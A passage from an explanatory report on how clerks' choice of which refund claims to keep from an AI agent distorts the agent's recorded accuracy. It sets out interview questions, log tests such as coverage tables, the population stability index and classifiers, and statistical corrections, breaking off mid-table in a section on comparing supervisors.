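The stake is what she personally gains from a correct outcome plus what she loses from a wrong one.

Suppose a clerk would need 15 minutes to decide one of the retailer's ambiguous claims and would get it right 95% of the time, while the agent would get it right 85% of the time. A wrong refund leads to complaints and explanations that are as bad for her as 200 minutes of extra work. If she can't check the agent's work quickly, handing the claim over saves her 15 minutes but makes a wrong refund 10 percentage points more likely, which is as bad for her as 20 minutes of extra work, so she keeps the claim.

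Now suppose she can check the agent's draft in 4 minutes and catch 80% of its mistakes. The chance of a correct refund rises to 96.4%, slightly better than her own, and she spends 5.8 minutes on average, including the claims she has to redo. She is 12 minutes better off handing it over. Or suppose she has no quick way to check, but nobody traces wrong refunds back to her, so her stake is only 100 minutes. Handing the claim over then loses her 10 minutes and saves her 15, so she passes it on without checking. The claim and the agent are the same in each case, and only the ease of checking or the blame for mistakes has changed.

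In the model, a worker also does best by handing over either all tasks of a given kind or none, so a small improvement in the AI or in her ability to check it can reverse her choice completely. Real clerks surely don't switch so sharply. But if the retailer has given its agent a clearer summary screen, clerks may no longer keep the same claims as in the month before.

Hard claims usually take longer as well, so a clerk saves more time by passing them on. We therefore can't tell from the model whether staff keep the hard cases or pass them on. Huang and colleagues cite experiments and field studies in which people relied on AI advice more for harder tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. If clerks did the same, the agent's record would understate its accuracy.

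Interviews with people who use AI agents every day support parts of the model. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They gave Claude work that was easy to check, self-contained, boring or of little consequence. They kept strategic decisions, design questions that called for "taste", and work that depended on unwritten knowledge of the code. Some also kept very small jobs, because explaining a ten-minute task would take longer than doing it. If refund clerks do the same, they keep both hard and easy cases, which have opposite effects on the agent's recorded accuracy. These were enthusiastic users at a company studying its own product, and their work was programming, so the proportions won't apply to a refund desk.

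On average, the same employees said that 44% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much accuracy people would give up for enjoyment. They asked 800 people online to play a manager who assigns projects either to an AI or to an employee, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the employee would enjoy the work. In the first experiment, with 200 of the participants, about 3.5 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy. Participants gave more weight to sparing the employee unpleasant work than to giving her pleasant work. The other 600 were told how important each project was. For them, it took 3.0 points of enjoyment to make up for one point of accuracy at low stakes and 6.1 at high stakes, so enjoyment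 counted for about half as much when the stakes were high. The choices were hypothetical and made for someone else, so a clerk choosing her own claims may well give enjoyment more weight.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, most of them outside work. People wanted more automation where they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less where they feared losing something fulfilling. In their written answers, many were happy for the agent to do most of a task if they kept the final say. Some clerks may keep claims only because they want the final say, even when they think the agent would handle them well.

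A clerk can also trust the agent too much or too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) gives a theoretical account in which people who overrate an AI put too little of their own effort into the work, and people who underrate it put in too much. A clerk who keeps claims with blurred photographs may be underrating the agent, so her answer is reliable evidence of which claims she keeps but not of whether the agent would fail on them.

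### How tools and pay steer the cases

Much of the sorting doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent. The first two rows of the next table translate what happened in PRAIM to a refund desk. The other rows follow from the clerk's calculation above and are untested guesses about what a retailer would see.

| Feature | What clerks are likely to do | Effect on the agent's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
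| The queue marks claims as "simple" before anyone opens them | Leave the simple ones to the agent and take the rest | Raises it |
| The agent's screen lacks something that hard claims need, such as the customer's earlier emails | Open hard claims in the old system | Raises it |
| A clerk answers for mistakes in refunds she released | Keep the doubtful claims | Raises it |
| The company pays a bonus per closed claim | Keep the quick claims | Lowers it |
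| The company sets a target for average handling time | Pass on the long claims | Lowers it |

A company can have several of these at once, and then nobody can predict their net effect from the list. But going through the list before talking to any clerks helps a manager know which answers to expect.

The number of waiting claims also matters. Emergency physicians tend to pick easier patients when they are busy, according to the field study in KC, Staats, Kouchaki and Gino's *Task Selection and Workload* (2020). On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors state who collected the data for their joint papers, Bradley Staats writes that Gino took no part in collecting or analysing the field data and was responsible for the paper's laboratory study. If refund clerks react to pressure as the physicians did, the agent's claims get harder in the weeks before Christmas, and a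 record from a quiet spring covers a different mix.

### What to ask, and what to watch

General questions get general answers. A clerk who hears "Do you ever keep difficult cases from the agent?" may say no and believe it, particularly if it sounds like an accusation. It works better to ask about claims she handled this week, with the queue open in front of her:

- Which of these claims did you take before the agent got to them? What did you see that made you take this one?
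- Which ones did you leave to the agent even though you had time to do them?
- What happened the last time you let the agent handle a claim like this?
- When do you go back to the old system, and what does it have that the agent's screen doesn't?
- How do you check a refund that the agent has prepared, and how long does it take you?
- What happens to you if a refund you released turns out to be wrong? What does your bonus depend on?
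- What do you do differently when the queue is long?
- Have you changed any of this since the agent started? When, and why?
- If you had to stop picking out claims tomorrow, which ones would worry you?

Each clerk should answer alone, because habits differ from person to person and people in a group tend to describe the official procedure. It also helps if the person asking isn't their supervisor. The radiologists talked about their habit in sessions about improving the software, where nobody was checking on them, and that setting would probably suit a refund desk too.

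Asking staff is a good way to learn which kinds of cases they keep and why, but a poor way to learn how many. METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, warned that people answer this sort of numerical question poorly. Developers in its first experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. Seven survey respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about the value of their work. METR could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. A clerk who says she keeps "maybe one claim in ten" could be keeping one in four, so the retailer should take the number from its logs.

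METR also recommends asking managers rather than the workers themselves, since managers may judge productivity with less bias. That advice seems only partly right for diversion. A manager can explain the written rules, the targets and the bonus scheme, and why they exist, but she is unlikely to know about a habit that leaves no record and that her staff never thought worth mentioning. The retailer should therefore also ask the clerks how they handle the queue.

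Watching clerks work shows what they forget to mention. An observer can sit with a clerk for an hour, write down which claims she takes and which she opens but leaves for the agent, and ask about each one while she still remembers it. The claims she opens and leaves are especially useful because a log may not distinguish them from claims she never looked at. Clerks behave differently when watched, so it helps to add a test that needs no observer. The retailer can show each clerk thirty old claims as they looked on arrival, without saying who handled them, and ask which she would keep. If two clerks choose very different claims, the agent's record depends on who was on shift.

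One round of interviews isn't enough if supervision lasts for months. Anthropic's employees called the line between what they delegate and what they keep a moving target, and design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of their use of Claude's coding tool in six months. At the retailer, clerks may hand over in the third month the kinds of claims they kept in the first, so a single accuracy figure for the whole period would mix different sets of claims. A second, shorter round of interviews just before the promotion decision would show which habits clerks still have.

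Asking clerks should produce a list of the features that lead them to take a claim, with the date each habit began. Some of these features will already be in the retailer's data, such as a second complaint from the same customer or an order with several items. Others, such as a blurred photograph or an angry tone, may have no field in the system, so someone will have to read a sample of claims and mark these features by hand before anyone can count them.

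## Detecting diversion in workflow logs

The retailer can learn from interviews which kinds of claim its clerks keep, and from its logs how many they keep. An analyst needs a record of every claim from arrival to final outcome, including the claims that never reached the agent. With that record, the first test is a count that can be done in a spreadsheet, and the later ones take an analyst a few days.

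### What the log has to contain

| Field | Why the analysis needs it | A fault to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | It marks the moment from which a clerk could take the claim | The system stores the time when somebody first opened the claim |
| Features at arrival, such as value, item, reason and earlier complaints | They define the segments | A clerk corrects the value later and overwrites the original |
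| Every assignment and reassignment, with the time and the person or rule behind it | It separates the $250 rule from a clerk's own choice | The system keeps only the latest owner |
| The time the agent started, and its version | It separates diversion from takeover | The agent's log lists only the claims it finished |
| Takeovers | They show where the agent struggled | A takeover looks like an ordinary clerk's claim |
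| Outcome, including the sum paid | It allows grading | "Closed" covers paid, refused and abandoned claims |
| Rework, such as reopened claims and second refunds | It reveals mistakes that surface later | A reopened claim gets a new number |

Official guidance covers only part of this list. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes advice on running OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent, and tells companies to keep all agent actions logged and attributable. AWS advises customers to log who made each review decision, when and why. That would capture a clerk who rejects a refund the agent has drafted, but not the clerk who assigned the torn coat to herself before the agent started, because she had nothing to review.

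US bank supervisors don't ask for a record of the cases staff keep either. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance in April, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For the older kinds of model it covers, its passage on monitoring deals with changes in products, clients and markets, and doesn't call for banks to record when staff override a model. A company could follow all three texts and still have no record of the cases its staff keep.

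The retailer can fill most of this gap by adding one field, a short menu where clerks select their reason for taking a claim from options drawn from the interviews. Busy clerks will often click the first option, so the system should also record the time and the clerk's name automatically.

### Rebuilding intake

The agent's log includes only claims that reach the agent, so in the week of 1,000 claims it lists 755 and omits the other 245. To find the missing claims, the retailer has to match the log against records from the places where claims come in, such as the returns form on its website and the support inbox. If the systems share no claim number, matching by order number within a window of a few days is usually enough.

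Some customers fill in the form and then email about the same problem, so the analyst has to merge duplicates. Suppose the form produced 870 records and the inbox 190, with 60 claims appearing in both, for a total of 1,000 distinct claims. If all 755 of the agent's claims came through the form, an analyst who used only the form would miss the 130 claims that were only emailed, all of which went to clerks, and would put coverage at 87% instead of 75.5%.

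The finance department's list of payments provides an independent check on the logs. If a refund matches no claim, a clerk probably settled it by phone without opening a record. This check misses refused claims, because they leave no payment. Dropping whatever doesn't match would hide diversion, because the claims that clerks handle in unusual ways are the most likely to have incomplete records.

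Some companies can avoid the reconstruction by letting the agent read every case first. IMDA describes Dayos, an automation company, whose agent reads every internal IT request and either resolves it or sends it to a person. Dayos sorts requests into three tiers by risk, and the agent may not act on the riskiest 10%, which include security changes. The agent still has a record of those requests, so Dayos can count what its rule removes. The record would still miss requests that employees make to a colleague in person.

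### Coverage by segment

With intake rebuilt, the analyst can calculate coverage for each segment and see whether a rule or a clerk removed the remaining claims.

| Segment | Arrived | Removed by the $250 rule | Kept by clerks | Handled by the agent | Coverage | Coverage of claims below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 0 | 35 | 665 | 95% | 95% |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 0 | 120 | 80 | 40% | 40% |
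| High-value | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 155 | 755 | 75.5% | 83% |

The high-value segment has the lowest coverage, but the written rule explains all of it. The clerks are choosing which claims to keep in the ambiguous segment. An analyst who can't separate claims kept by rule from claims kept by choice would probably investigate the high-value segment instead.

Seasonal change can also look like diversion. If high-value claims double to 200 in December and routine ones fall to 600, overall coverage drops from 75.5% to 67% even though the clerks behave as before. Coverage within each segment stays the same, so the analyst should check it before concluding that clerks have become more protective. New products cause a similar false alarm when a manager sends all claims about them to clerks for the first month. The log should record that instruction as a rule, with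 the dates it applied.

Broad segments can hide diversion. Suppose the agent handles 40% of 200 ambiguous claims. If 80 of those claims come from customers who have complained before, and clerks keep 76 of the 80, the agent handles only 5% of that group and 63% of the rest. But very small segments give unreliable figures. If the agent handles 3 claims out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its coverage runs from about 7% to 65%. The interview answers are the best guide to which segments to split.

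### The population stability index

A company with fifty segments may want one number that sums up how far the agent's mix differs from intake. Banks have such a number for loan applicants, the population stability index, which they use to check that today's applicants still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit-scoring model. For each segment, the analyst takes its share of the handled claims and its share of intake, and adds up

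(handled share − intake share) × ln(handled share / intake share)

| Segment | Share of intake | Share of handled claims | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70.0% | 88.1% | 0.042 |
| Ambiguous | 20.0% | 10.6% | 0.060 |
| High-value | 10.0% | 1.3% | 0.175 |
| Total | | | 0.277 |

An index of zero means that the two mixes are identical. By convention, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 is considered a material change. The retailer's index is 0.28, which is above the highest threshold.

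Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (*The Population Resemblance Statistic*, 2023) trace these levels to a 1994 work by Lewis and call them arbitrary because they don't account for sample size or the number of categories. In their simulations, 50 cases drawn from an unchanged population and spread over ten categories gave an index of 0.25 or more 24% of the time. With 200 cases, this practically never happened. A retailer that calculated the index for each clerk every day would get many false alarms.

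The written $250 rule can also cause false alarms, because the index would be 0.20 even if clerks kept nothing by choice. To isolate the clerks' choices, the analyst has to leave out the 90 claims that the rule removed and compare the agent's 755 claims with the 910 below the limit. The index is then 0.099, just inside the range that by convention needs no action, even though clerks kept 60% of the ambiguous claims that week.

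The index of 0.099 is far too large to be chance. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases follows a chi-square distribution. With three segments and 755 claims, the index would exceed about 0.008 less than one time in twenty if clerks chose claims without regard to segment. Potgieter and colleagues suggest a more useful standard: decide beforehand how far any category's share may move. Ambiguous claims make up 22% of claims below the limit but only 10.6% of those the agent handled, so a tolerance of five percentage points would flag them.

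A small shift can also be damaging. The selection that led the German mammography researchers to replace their planned analysis gives an index of only 0.015.

For thin weeks, Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, provide an error margin. They tracked the index for loan applications week by week. It jumped in April 2020, when lockdown cut applications to as few as 82 in a week, but the margin was very wide. From May it was raised by less but stayed up, with the margin clear of zero, and they treat only this second movement as a real change. Their standard error is the square root of the sum, over all segments, of

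(difference in shares)² × (1 / cases in the first group + 1 / cases in the second group)

The formula assumes two separate groups, so the retailer should compare handled claims with diverted claims rather than with intake, which includes the handled claims. This gives an index of 3.1, plus or minus 0.4. The usual levels don't apply, because two groups that the clerks have separated differ far more from each other than either does from intake as a whole.

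The index is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the record overstates or understates the agent's accuracy. It is 0.10 in the earlier example of clerks chasing a bonus, where the record understates accuracy. Its size is also a poor guide to errors. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022), a paper on language software, points out that a large change in the features of the cases may leave performance intact. For example, the clerk who keeps the French claims could push the index past 0.25 without distorting the record.

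### Predicting who got the claim

Coverage tables and the index depend on segments defined in advance. A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort cases into groups, can search for combinations of features nobody thought of. The analyst trains it to predict from the arrival features of past claims whether each went to the agent or a clerk, then tests it on weeks left out of the training. If it predicts well, the two groups differ in their recorded arrival features. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes this as a common way to compare data with many features, and *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) notes that such a classifier is meant to find selection bias, among other things.

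The share of correct predictions is a poor measure here because the agent handles 83% of claims below the $250 limit. A program that always predicted "agent" would be right 83% of the time, and one that used the segments would be right 87% of the time, which looks hardly better. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* uses 50% correct as the baseline for "no difference", but only for groups of equal size.

The AUC (area under the curve) works for groups of unequal size. It is the chance that the classifier, given one claim the agent handled and one a clerk kept, rates the agent's claim as more likely to have gone to the agent, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means the recorded features don't help tell the two apart, and 1.0 means they always do. Using only the three segments, the retailer's score is 0.84 for claims below the limit, so the AUC clearly shows the clerks' sorting, although the stability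 index stayed under its first alarm level. Including the claims above the limit raises the score to 0.89, but the extra 0.05 only reflects the written rule.

The classifier should use only information available when the claim arrived. If the data include the number of notes on a claim, it will learn that clerks write notes and the agent doesn't, and it will score close to 1.0 without showing anything about which claims clerks chose to keep. An analyst who sees a very high score should therefore suspect the data first. The score would also rise if claims were routed by language, if furniture claims went to a specialist team, or if a new product line were added, whether or not the agent would have failed on those claims.

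The individual predictions are often more useful than the score. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of ways to detect changes in data, uses the classifier's confidence to pick out the cases most typical of the changed group for a person to look at. At the retailer, the thirty claims that the classifier is most certain went to a clerk show the clerks' habits most clearly. It also helps to read thirty claims that the classifier expected the agent to get but a clerk kept. The clerk had a reason that the recorded features don't contain, and thirty claims may be enough to guess it.

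### Signals that need no measure of difficulty

All these tests need features that say something about the claims. Three other signals need only times, names and outcomes.

The first sign of diversion is how quickly staff pick up different kinds of cases. JournalFeed's *Do residents cherry-pick patients?* (2016) summarizes a study by Patterson and colleagues at an emergency department where residents, doctors still in training, chose their own patients. The 30,382 patients waited in a room for a median of six minutes before a resident signed up. After adjusting for urgency, crowding and other factors, the researchers found that residents signed up fastest for ankle injuries, allergic reactions and wrist injuries, and slowest for abdominal problems, numbness and vaginal bleeding. They suspect that residents preferred simpler cases, but couldn't confirm the motive from the data.

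A clerk who reassigns a claim to herself three minutes after it arrives can't have learned much beyond the arrival details, so she probably chose it by type. The analyst can list these fast reassignments by claim reason, after removing those made within a second of arrival, which come from rules, and those a supervisor made in a batch to spread the morning's work. If the agent starts on claims almost immediately, clerks have no time to divert them first, and the same choices will appear as takeovers in the first minute.

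The second signal is a clerk who keeps a far larger share of claims than her colleagues do. Clerks keep 155 of the 910 claims below the limit, an average of 17%. If the queue offers each claim to one clerk first, a clerk who kept 30 of the 100 she was offered is about 3.5 standard deviations above average, which chance can't plausibly explain. Keeping 6 of 20, also 30%, could easily be luck.

A clerk who stands out may be a specialist. *Cherry Picking Patients* (McCoin, 2021) summarizes a study of nine years of records from one hospital, where surgery residents had about twice the odds of other residents of treating a patient with a cut. Male residents had about a third lower odds than female residents of treating a breast complaint. The retailer's French speaker would stand out in the same way. So the analyst should check whether a clerk has a specialty before asking why she keeps so many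 claims. This comparison also can't detect a habit that all the clerks share.

The third signal is that diverted claims take longer, involve more money or come back more often. Clerks' current times are best compared with their own times from before the agent arrived, when they handled every kind of claim, because the agent is quicker than a clerk at everything. Suppose a clerk needs 6 minutes for a routine claim, 15 for an ambiguous one and 20 for a high-value one. Her average rises from 9.2 minutes on the whole mix to 15.6 minutes on the claims that clerks now keep. The retailer could detect this rise without sorting claims into segments.

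Clerks might also have slowed down for another reason, such as new software or a quieter day that lets them be thorough. Reopened claims are ambiguous too, because a claim can come back either because it was hard or because the clerk was careless. Higher claim values are mostly due to the $250 rule. None of the three signals is convincing on its own, but if clerks also take longer on claims they picked up within minutes, and one clerk accounts for many of those claims, the retailer has good reason to investigate.

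### When nobody is free to choose

Night shifts, absences and long queues can stop clerks from choosing which cases to keep. The agent's case mix at those times shows what they had been taking out. Economists call this a natural experiment, because nobody arranged it for research.

Chang and Obermeyer (2020), in *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*, studied 294,915 visits to the emergency department of one academic hospital between 2010 and 2015. Its 62 attending physicians could choose their patients from a screen that showed age, sex, urgency and main complaint. The researchers compared the patients each physician saw, adjusting for the hour, weekday, month and year of arrival. They used only characteristics that a physician could see before choosing, which excluded insurance and first language, for example.

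The physicians most inclined to choose urgent patients had about 1.3 times the odds of seeing one as those least inclined. Some preferred older and sicker patients and others preferred younger and healthier ones, so the physicians as a group didn't simply favour easy cases. They did choose easier cases as a shift went on. The last patients they saw were on average 5.1 years younger than the first, and had about half the odds of being in the two most urgent categories. The physicians may have been tired, or wanted to leave on time or hand over fewer complicated cases. At the retailer, a clerk near the end of her day might likewise pass harder claims to the agent. Breaking coverage down by the hour of the shift could help detect this.

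Between midnight and 7 a.m., one physician was on duty and had to see everyone. Chang and Obermeyer found no statistically significant differences between physicians in those hours and concluded that the variation had been eliminated. One would expect that result, but their numbers support it only weakly. Their F statistic compares the differences between physicians with those that chance would produce, and a value near 1 means there are no differences beyond chance. The excess over 1 falls in proportion as the number of visits falls, and the night had 40,925 visits, about a sixth as many as the rest of the day. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of what F would have been at night if the physicians' preferences had stayed the same.

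| Patient characteristic | F, 7 a.m. to midnight | F, overnight | F expected overnight with unchanged preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Urgency | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Other illnesses | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Urgency is the only measure that varies less at night than we would expect from the smaller number of visits, and that drop could be chance. The conclusion is probably right, since a lone physician can hardly choose her patients, but a null result in a small sample is poor evidence for it. The study also looks at physicians choosing among patients and involves no AI.

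Chang and Obermeyer show how much selection can distort a comparison. When they corrected for the patients each physician preferred, 48 of the 62 physicians moved to a different fifth of the ranking by average charges. Preferences didn't differ by physicians' sex or experience, so comparing groups would have missed the differences between individuals. The retailer should likewise compare clerks individually.

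To avoid the problem with the night sample, the retailer can compare the agent's night and day coverage. Suppose its clerks go home at ten and the agent prepares refunds overnight for a clerk to release in the morning. Of the week's 200 ambiguous claims, 33 arrive at night, and the agent starts on 31 of them (94%). It handles only 49 of the 167 that arrive by day (29%). That difference is too large to be chance, but the night sample is much too small to measure accuracy. If the agent got 26 of the 31 right (84%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 93%.

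The comparison works only if the agent starts on the night claims before the clerks return. If those claims wait in the queue until eight o'clock, the clerks will pick from them, and the analyst can see this in the log's start times. The analyst should also check that night claims resemble day claims, because people who claim at night may have different problems.

A clerk's absence gives a similar comparison. If the clerk who keeps blurred photographs is on holiday for two weeks and coverage of ambiguous claims rises from 40% to 65%, then falls back on her return, her habit is the likely cause. Coverage of routine claims shouldn't move, so if it does, something else changed in those two weeks, perhaps the agent's version or the number of customers. A backlog is harder to interpret because clerks under pressure may stop picking claims or may start keeping the quick ones, which have opposite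 effects on the agent's mix. If clerks keep the same claims whatever the pressure, or a colleague with the same habit covers for the absent one, coverage won't change and the retailer won't detect the habit.

Where clerks differ a lot, the differences can also help to estimate the agent's accuracy on the claims they keep.

### Difficulty that no field records

Suppose all 1,000 claims look alike in the data, and the clerks keep the 100 with blurred photographs. The system stores the photographs but has no field for their quality. The agent gets 97% of its 900 claims right and would get 60% of the other 100 right, so its record overstates its accuracy on all 1,000 by 3.7 points. Yet coverage is about 90% in every segment, the stability index is close to zero and the classifier scores 0.5. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and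 colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with credit models. The measures banks use can't detect a factor that lies outside the recorded attributes, and when they do detect a change, they don't show why it happened.

Clean results from the three arrival-feature tests are therefore weak evidence that nobody is sorting. Handling times might reveal the claims with blurred photographs, since clerks would spend longer on them. A more direct method is to have people read the claims. The analyst draws 100 claims that a clerk kept and 100 that the agent handled, from the same weeks and segments, and pairs them at random. A reviewer sees each pair as it looked on arrival, photographs included, without knowing who handled which, and says which claim looks harder. If the clerks aren't sorting by difficulty, she should pick the clerk's claim in about half of the pairs, and her count would rarely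 fall outside 40 to 60 by chance. If she picks it in 75, the clerks are keeping claims that look harder, whatever the coverage table shows.

The reviewer should not see the notes, because clerks write more of them than the agent does and a long file makes a claim look complicated. She should also give a reason for each choice, because recurring reasons, such as a blurred photograph, can become new fields on the claim form. Like a clerk, she can judge only what looks hard to a person, and she can't account for problems that start after the agent has begun work.

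## Estimating accuracy on the full mix before promotion

The tests on the logs can show that clerks sort claims, but a manager deciding on promotion needs to know how many of all 1,000 claims the agent would get right. Economists call this a selective labels problem, because somebody's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released him, and a bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it lent her the money. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy calculated from the observed cases alone may misrepresent true performance, and that a company could then file a misleading figure when a law such as the EU AI Act requires it to show appropriate accuracy.

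The retailer can estimate full-mix accuracy in several ways. Some need only a spreadsheet, while the most reliable is to run the agent on claims that clerks kept. The methods differ mainly in their assumptions about the 245 diverted claims.

### Reweighting by segment

The simplest correction keeps the agent's accuracy in each segment but weights it by the segment's share of intake:

full-mix accuracy = sum over segments of (share of intake × accuracy on handled claims)

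For the retailer, the estimated accuracy on the full mix is 0.70 × 97% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 70% = 91.9%, compared with a measured accuracy of 95.4%. The estimate is right only if, within each segment, the claims clerks keep are no harder for the agent than the ones they pass on.

Suppose the ambiguous and high-value claims that staff keep are harder than the ones the agent handles, so that its true accuracy is 80% on all ambiguous claims and 62% on all high-value ones. The agent still gets 85% and 70% right on the claims it handles, so its record does not change. Full-mix accuracy is now 90.1%, but reweighting still gives 91.9%. Reweighting has removed 3.5 points of a 5.3-point overstatement. The remaining 1.8 points are expensive because eight of the 18 extra errors are on high-value claims. At the costs assumed earlier, the agent's errors would cost about $199,000 a week, compared with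 the $157,000 predicted from the reweighted figures.

Finer segments can reduce the problem. Suppose the analyst splits off the 80 ambiguous claims from customers who have complained before. Clerks kept all but four of these, and the agent got three of the four right. The agent also handled 76 other ambiguous claims and got 65 right. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of all ambiguous claims gives 81.3% for the segment, much closer to the true 80% than the earlier 85%. But the improvement depends on only four claims, and the 95% confidence interval for the agent's accuracy on claims like those is about 30% to 95%.

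High-value claims have the same weakness. Seven correct out of ten gives an interval from about 40% to 89%, and this segment makes up a tenth of intake. The interval for the whole reweighted estimate is about 3.4 points either way, more than twice as wide as the interval for measured accuracy. The ten high-value claims account for about 70% of the estimate's variance, which a manager would not guess from "91.9%, based on 755 claims".

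### Weighting individual claims

When many features matter, there are too many segments to fill. Inverse-probability weighting avoids this by giving each claim its own weight. The analyst estimates the chance that a claim with these features would reach the agent, for instance with the classifier built from the logs, and divides by it:

full-mix accuracy = (1 / number of claims in intake) × sum over handled claims of (1 if correct, 0 if not) / (chance of reaching the agent)

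Each ambiguous claim the agent handled had a 40% chance of reaching it, so it counts as 2.5 claims, representing itself and 1.5 that a clerk kept. A routine claim counts as 1.05 and a high-value one as 10. With only the three segments as features, the estimated accuracy is again 91.9%.

Liu and colleagues state the two conditions under which such weighting gives the right answer. First, outcomes must be missing at random, meaning that among claims with the same recorded features, whether a clerk kept the claim is unrelated to how the agent would have done. A blurred photograph that no field records breaks this condition, just as it defeats reweighting. Second, there must be strict overlap, meaning that every kind of claim has at least some minimum chance of reaching the agent.

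The $250 rule breaks strict overlap, because no claim above the limit ever reached the agent. Counting each of the ten high-value claims it did handle as ten claims hides this, since the agent never handled the other 90. Small chances also cause trouble. A claim that had one chance in fifty of reaching the agent counts as fifty, so whether the agent got that one claim right moves the estimate for 1,000 claims by five points. If the classifier predicts the clerks' choices almost perfectly, that is therefore a reason to worry about the weights.

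Analysts often respond by trimming, which means dropping cases with extreme probabilities. If the retailer dropped every kind of claim with less than a 20% chance of reaching the agent, the estimate would rise to 94.3%. That figure is correct for routine and ambiguous claims but leaves out the ones most likely to cause expensive mistakes.

Eisemann and colleagues faced extreme probabilities in the German mammography study because some teams of radiologists nearly always chose the same viewer. They compared several corrections in simulations, and only overlap weighting gave unbiased results with enough statistical power. It weights each examination in one group by its chance of having landed in the other, so an examination counts less the more predictable its group was, and very little if its group was almost certain. They checked the results using inverse-probability weighting with various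 trimming thresholds and a separate comparison within each combination of team and AI tag, and both gave similar results.

Overlap weighting suits a comparison of two ways of working because it concentrates on examinations that radiologists did read both ways. The retailer, however, needs to estimate the agent's accuracy on all claims, because after promotion the agent will receive every claim, including the thousands of plain ones that no clerk would have kept. Overlap weighting gives each claim the agent handled a weight equal to its chance of having gone to a clerk, which is 0.05 for routine claims, 0.60 for ambiguous ones and 0.90 for high-value ones. The agent's weighted accuracy is 87.9%, but that is for a mix of 37% routine, 53% ambiguous and 10% high-value claims, whereas 70% of intake is routine. The manager therefore can't use it to predict the agent's accuracy after promotion.

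### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who isn't willing to assume anything about the diverted claims can still set limits. At worst, the agent would get all of them wrong, and at best it would get them all right:

lowest possible = coverage × measured accuracy

highest possible = coverage × measured accuracy + (1 − coverage)

For the retailer, the limits are 72.0% and 96.5%. The gap between them always equals the share of claims that clerks divert, so it can narrow only if clerks divert a smaller share or there is new evidence about the diverted claims. The limits also treat the count of 720 correct claims as exact, so they don't include the usual random error.

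Such wide limits rarely justify promotion, but they can rule it out. If the retailer requires 97% accuracy on all claims, the agent falls short under any assumption about the clerks. The limits are much narrower for routine claims than for the other segments. The agent's accuracy must lie between 92.2% and 97.2% on all routine claims, between 34% and 94% on ambiguous ones, and between 7% and 97% on high-value ones. A retailer that would accept 92% on routine claims could promote the agent for those without settling the argument about the others.

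### How much unrecorded difficulty would change the decision

More plausible assumptions lie between "the clerks sort at random" and "the agent fails on everything they keep". Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, put both extremes into one framework. The analyst chooses how far the rate of an outcome among unobserved cases may differ from the rate among observed cases with the same recorded features. Allowing no difference gives the reweighted figure, and allowing any difference gives the worst-case bounds.

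One version of this states the difference as a multiple. Suppose that in each segment the agent would make errors on the diverted claims k times as often as on those it handled. With the retailer's figures, this gives

full-mix accuracy = 96.5% − 4.6 points × k

| Error rate on diverted claims, compared with handled ones | Full-mix accuracy | Weekly cost of the agent's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 94.2% | $88,000 |
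| The same | 91.9% | $157,000 |
| 1.5 times as high | 89.6% | $226,000 |
| Twice as high | 87.3% | $296,000 |
| Three times as high | 82.7% | $434,000 |

The manager can then calculate how much worse the agent could do on the diverted claims and still meet her standard. If she requires 90%, its error rate on those claims can be at most about 1.4 times its rate on the others. Rambachan and colleagues call this kind of threshold a breakdown level. In their study of personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, an analysis that ignored unrecorded differences suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large those differences would have to be for the disparity to disappear.

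The arithmetic doesn't show whether a multiple of 1.4 is plausible. In the invented case where full-mix accuracy is 90.1%, the agent's error rate on the diverted claims is 1.39 times as high, so the agent barely passes. The blind reading of paired claims described earlier helps a little. If a reviewer finds the clerks' claims harder in 75 pairs out of 100, a multiple of 1 is hard to defend, but the result doesn't show how large the multiple is.

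Other sensitivity analyses rely on assumptions about how strongly an unrecorded factor might have influenced the people who selected the cases. Rambachan and colleagues prefer assumptions about outcomes, because analysts find it difficult to reason about how past decision makers weighed unrecorded factors. That seems right for a refund desk, where a manager can judge whether the agent would make twice as many mistakes on the claims her clerks keep, and can test that judgment by replaying a few of them.

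### Extrapolating across supervisors

If several people supervise the agent and some trust it more than others, we can use those differences to estimate how accurate it would be if they diverted no claims. Suppose the queue assigns each claim at random to one of four supervisors, who decides whether to leave it to the agent.

| Supervisor | Coverage | Agent's accuracy on the claims she left to it |
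|---|---|---|
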